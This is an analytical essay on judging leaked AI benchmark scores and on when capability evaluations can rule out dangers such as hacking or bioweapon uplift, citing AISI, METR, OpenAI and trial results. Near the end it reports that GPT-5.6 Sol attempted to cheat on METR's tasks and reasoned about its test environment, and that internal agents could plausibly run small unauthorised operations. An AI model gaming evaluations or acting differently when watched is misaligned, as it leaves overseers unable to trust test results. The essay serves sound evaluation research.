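In August 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money, another leak about the same model circulated online, this time in a document offering investors a share in the company. Its author, whose motive was unusually visible, claimed that the unreleased finished version of V4 Pro was only 0.3% behind Claude's flagship at programming.

四月 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness负责人吐槽“融资材料”吹过头*, traced the figure to DeepSeek's own April report, which gives V4 Pro 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.6 80.8%. The first score is about 0.25% lower than the second in relative terms, which 四月 rounds to 0.3%. The exact difference is 0.2475%, which rounds to 0.2%, so this explanation is likely but not proven. If it is correct, the "leak" was a public score for an older version, on one benchmark, compared with a Claude model that Anthropic had since replaced. The fund in the document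 charged investors 10% up front, compared with the usual 1% to 3%, and 四月 concludes that a broker, not DeepSeek, probably wrote the document.

The article also shows how more numbers of this kind get made. To illustrate the claim, 四月 took 0.3% off Claude Opus 5's published scores and got about 83.5% for V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a result nobody had measured. If someone copied the figure into a screenshot without the explanation, it would look just like a leaked result.

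The leaker's motives can also bias a genuine leak. An employee or investor who wants to impress can share only the best results from a real table, which makes the model look better than it is, just as selective publication does.

### Putting probabilities on a leak

A reader can combine these considerations using Bayes' rule. A leak has three broad explanations: the scores are genuine and describe the model as released, they are genuine but describe another configuration, or someone made them up. The reader gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

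The starting probabilities depend mostly on where the leak came from. For an unsigned image of scores for a model that is weeks or months from release, suppose there is a 10% chance that the scores describe the model as released, a 20% chance that they describe another configuration, and a 70% chance that they are fabricated. Another configuration is more likely than the released one because the image doesn't specify the checkpoint, tools or number of attempts, and DeepSeek still had time to change the model. An obvious financial motive would justify raising the 70%.

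The evidence is the Tier 4 row together with the reported denial. If the image were genuine, someone must have added a false row, or BestHub must have badly misreported Sevilla's reply. Suppose the probability of this evidence is 3% if the image is genuine and 30% if it is forged, since a forger might well include a famous benchmark without checking who could run it. Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the answer. We can leave out the AIME score, since real and invented tables could both contain it.

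| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, model as released | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Genuine, another configuration | 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Fabricated | 70% | 30% | 21% | 96% |

We can use these probabilities to estimate how far the leaked 83.7% should move a forecast. Suppose a reader expected V4's official score to be 80% before seeing the image. She would expect 83.7% if the image were genuine and described the released model, perhaps 82% if it described another configuration, and still 80% if it were fabricated. Weighting these by the updated probabilities gives 80.1%, so the image should raise her estimate by a tenth of a point.

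The inputs are judgements, so other values are worth trying. A more trusting reader might start with 40%, 40% and 20%. Given the same evidence, she would arrive at a 71% probability of fabrication and an estimate of 80.8%, so even she should have ignored most of the supposed jump.

The Gemini card was at Google's own web address, so it was very unlikely to be fabricated, and its table labelled the main settings, such as "no tools". A reader could reasonably have used those scores almost unchanged to forecast what Google would announce. The Grok figures belonged mostly under "another configuration". Because they came from xAI's documentation, an outsider had probably not invented them. But their settings were missing or inconsistent, so 35% was only a rough guide to what the model would score under some unknown conditions.

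### The leaks nobody remembers

Four past cases are too few to set the starting probabilities precisely. Three of the four documents here were real, but even if they were a random sample of leaks, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 30% to 95%.

The leaks people remember aren't a random sample of all leaks. People remember a leak when a well-known model follows it or when it causes a loud argument. Suppose 50 leaks appear in a year and 10 are genuine. If people remember 8 of the genuine leaks and 4 of the 40 fakes, two thirds of the leaks they remember are genuine, although only one fifth of all the leaks are.

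Rumours about DeepSeek V4's release date have already faded in this way. BestHub expected the model in mid-February, and La Opinión reported that many users had settled on 3 March, but DeepSeek released it in April. We can learn even less from a leak about a model that is never released, because no official score exists to compare it with.

To reliably estimate how often leaks are accurate, someone would have to record every leak on the day it appears, with its source and stated settings, before anyone knows whether it is correct.

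## When can a short evaluation rule out a dangerous capability?

Most published and leaked scores support claims that a model can do something. Safety decisions often depend on the opposite claim, for example that a model can't break into a company network or help a beginner make a virus, which is harder to establish. One success shows that the model has the ability, once the evaluator has checked that it didn't cheat, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, was unlucky, or needed better tools or more time.

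### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

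| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

The bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, since the lower limit is zero. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 out of 10 goes a little higher, to 31%.

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, someone who tries a thousand times can expect ten successes and is almost certain to get at least one. An evaluator who makes ten attempts would see no successes about nine times out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that a thousand tries have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 58,000 failures in a row. Most evaluators can't run even 300 attempts at a long task, which would use 30 billion tokens at 100 million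 per attempt, the budget on AISI's simulated networks.

Repetition helps an attacker most when failed attempts take little time or money, go unnoticed and are easy to tell apart from successes. Someone probing a copy of a program on their own computer meets these conditions better than someone in a laboratory, where a failed attempt can take weeks.

The bound also applies only to the kind of task tested, so 60 failures at one task give little information about others. If a model tries 60 varied tasks once each and fails them all, its average success rate is limited to 5%, but it could still reach that average by always succeeding at one task in twenty.

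A model may also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the dangerous capability. An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections, so the result didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

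### The bound holds only for the set-up tested

Evaluators can make the statistical bound as tight as they like and still miss an ability that their set-up doesn't bring out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration.

Tests on AISI's simulated company network show that such a bound can be far too low. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack on that network when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million tokens per attempt could therefore have run 1,000 attempts, seen no successes and reported an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. With 100 million tokens, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

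*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI paper behind much of that post, measured the effect on five public benchmarks. It gave six models from 2025 and 2026 much more inference compute than usual, and let them summarise their earlier work when their context windows filled up and keep submitting answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
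|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's post reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra budget hardly helped any model on the medical benchmark.

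These averages are rough. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed greatly between models. The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. This setup is a fair test for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but it may overstate what a model can do for someone who can't check its answers.

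AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

Newer models also benefit more from a large token budget. In AISI's data from the past year, the trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A test with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model can do.

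Plotting successes against tokens used can show whether the budget was large enough. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. All ten models that AISI tested on its hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a different harness can still greatly raise the score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

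### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its developer also has to consider how dangerous it could become with more training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to produce this worst case themselves before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

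Both versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in biology and cybersecurity. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached "High" in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biological tests.

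This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because OpenAI used its own training methods to try to disprove its conclusion. But the argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If it underestimated o3, a model that scores below o3 could still be dangerous. The result also covers only the training that OpenAI tried in 2025. Someone with better methods or data could later make the model more capable, and a developer can't recall weights already downloaded.

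### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Even a well-elicited benchmark score doesn't show how much a model would help a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this help in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

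The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The interval includes everything from a cut of three quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times, so the result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

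Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the language-model group reached that step. But like the steps in AISI's simulated attack, these aren't independent.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. This doesn't prove a benefit either, because the interval includes both no effect and a lower success rate, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

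The upper limit is probably the most useful number for a safety decision. It implies that a tenfold increase in beginners' success on a typical task of this kind is very unlikely, at least under the trial's conditions. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which makes the test stricter. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help.

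The trial also used old models. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and didn't get GPT-5 until day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and a trial of 2025 models can't establish whether that caution was necessary.

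### METR's verdict without a robust measurement

METR assessed whether the largest of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, could automate AI research. Its usual measurement failed because the estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored Sol's attempts to cheat. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework.

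METR inferred this from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, updated answers to a risk questionnaire and information about internal incidents.

Rough evidence can be enough to rule out a dangerous capability when models are far below the threshold. If the best existing models are nowhere near automating AI research, a model only slightly better than them isn't either, whatever its exact time horizon. This argument gets weaker as models approach the threshold. Past trends don't reliably show whether a new model has broken the trend, which a test before release should detect. The scores that could have revealed a jump came from the company that wanted to release the model.

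METR's published conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI rates Sol below "High", the level under "Critical", for self-improvement in its system card, and METR's conclusion doesn't cover that lower threshold. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it can freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight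 or accountability".

A company's right to block a report mainly affects what readers can infer when no report appears. If the company can't alter the wording, a published reassuring report is as credible as it would have been without the veto. But readers can no longer assume that they would also have seen a worrying one. A long series of reassuring reports is therefore weaker evidence about an industry than it looks, even if each report is honest.

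METR argues that repeated company-wide assessments would judge the risk from misaligned AI better than testing one model at the time of its release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such assessment, of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The report is partly addressed to METR's donors, so it naturally presents the project in a good light.

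### What developers disclose about their own tests

Few models get an outside verdict of that kind, so readers usually have to rely on the developer's own report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk.

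Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or in part by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. For its best-documented test, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and specifying what results would have changed the conclusion. If a report doesn't specify those results, a reader can't tell whether the test could have led the developer to call the model dangerous.

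Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggests no progress. That version asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version that asked for all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling.

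Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which are a natural threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the scores were close enough that chance might explain the difference. The comparison slightly favours the model, since the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

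All three reports came out before STREAM. The three researchers who compared them helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment on their judgements. They think reporting has become more detailed over time, so the counts shouldn't be read as a description of current practice.

Governments have begun to publish guidance on running such tests. CAISI wrote NIST's draft AI 800-2 for the technical staff of organisations that test language models, and accepted comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but recommends them as a common tool for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

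The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives more specific advice on elicitation. The network asks evaluators to score every model in the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts and settings to each model when the goal is to find out what it can do. It also suggests assessing risk with worst-case statistics instead of averages.

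The network's most important warning is against adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test. On a 60-item benchmark, that would leave only 12 to 18 items, and a model that failed all of them could still have a success rate as high as 22% with 12 items or 15% with 18.

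Using separate items to adjust prompts and to test the model matters less when the model scores zero. Adjusting prompts on the test items tends to raise the score, so if the model still fails every item, the evidence against a dangerous capability is stronger. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger can therefore reasonably use all 60 items for both purposes, as long as she keeps fresh items in case the model starts to succeed.

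The document leaves out several kinds of test that matter for dangerous capabilities, including tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps people. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a set of failures is enough to rule out a capability.

### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. A developer who misses a danger may release a model that helps someone cause serious harm, while restricting a safe model makes it less useful to its users.

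OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but admits that they "can create friction for benign users". It lets people whose prompts are blocked retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI also argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access helps defenders. The company profits from broad access, but a restriction can still reduce safety if it mostly stops people from repairing software.

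If restrictions would cost C and prevent a harm of size H, they are worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than C/H. That threshold is 10% if the harm is ten times as large as the cost, and 1% if it is a hundred times as large.

An invented example shows what testing can add. Before any tests, an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe. She gives a 15% chance that it has a dangerous ability and would succeed in one attempt out of ten with her set-up, and a 5% chance that the ability would appear only with a much larger budget. She then sees nothing but failures:

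| Attempts, all failures | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

With a threshold of 10%, sixty failures would justify releasing the model without restrictions, but ten would not. With a threshold of 1%, no number of failures would be enough, because more attempts with the same set-up can't reduce the chance that the token budget for each attempt was too small. A few much longer attempts, using the same total number of tokens as the last 940, would be more informative.

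Developers also have options between full release and full restriction. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders, and can tighten or loosen its safeguards as it learns more. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release.
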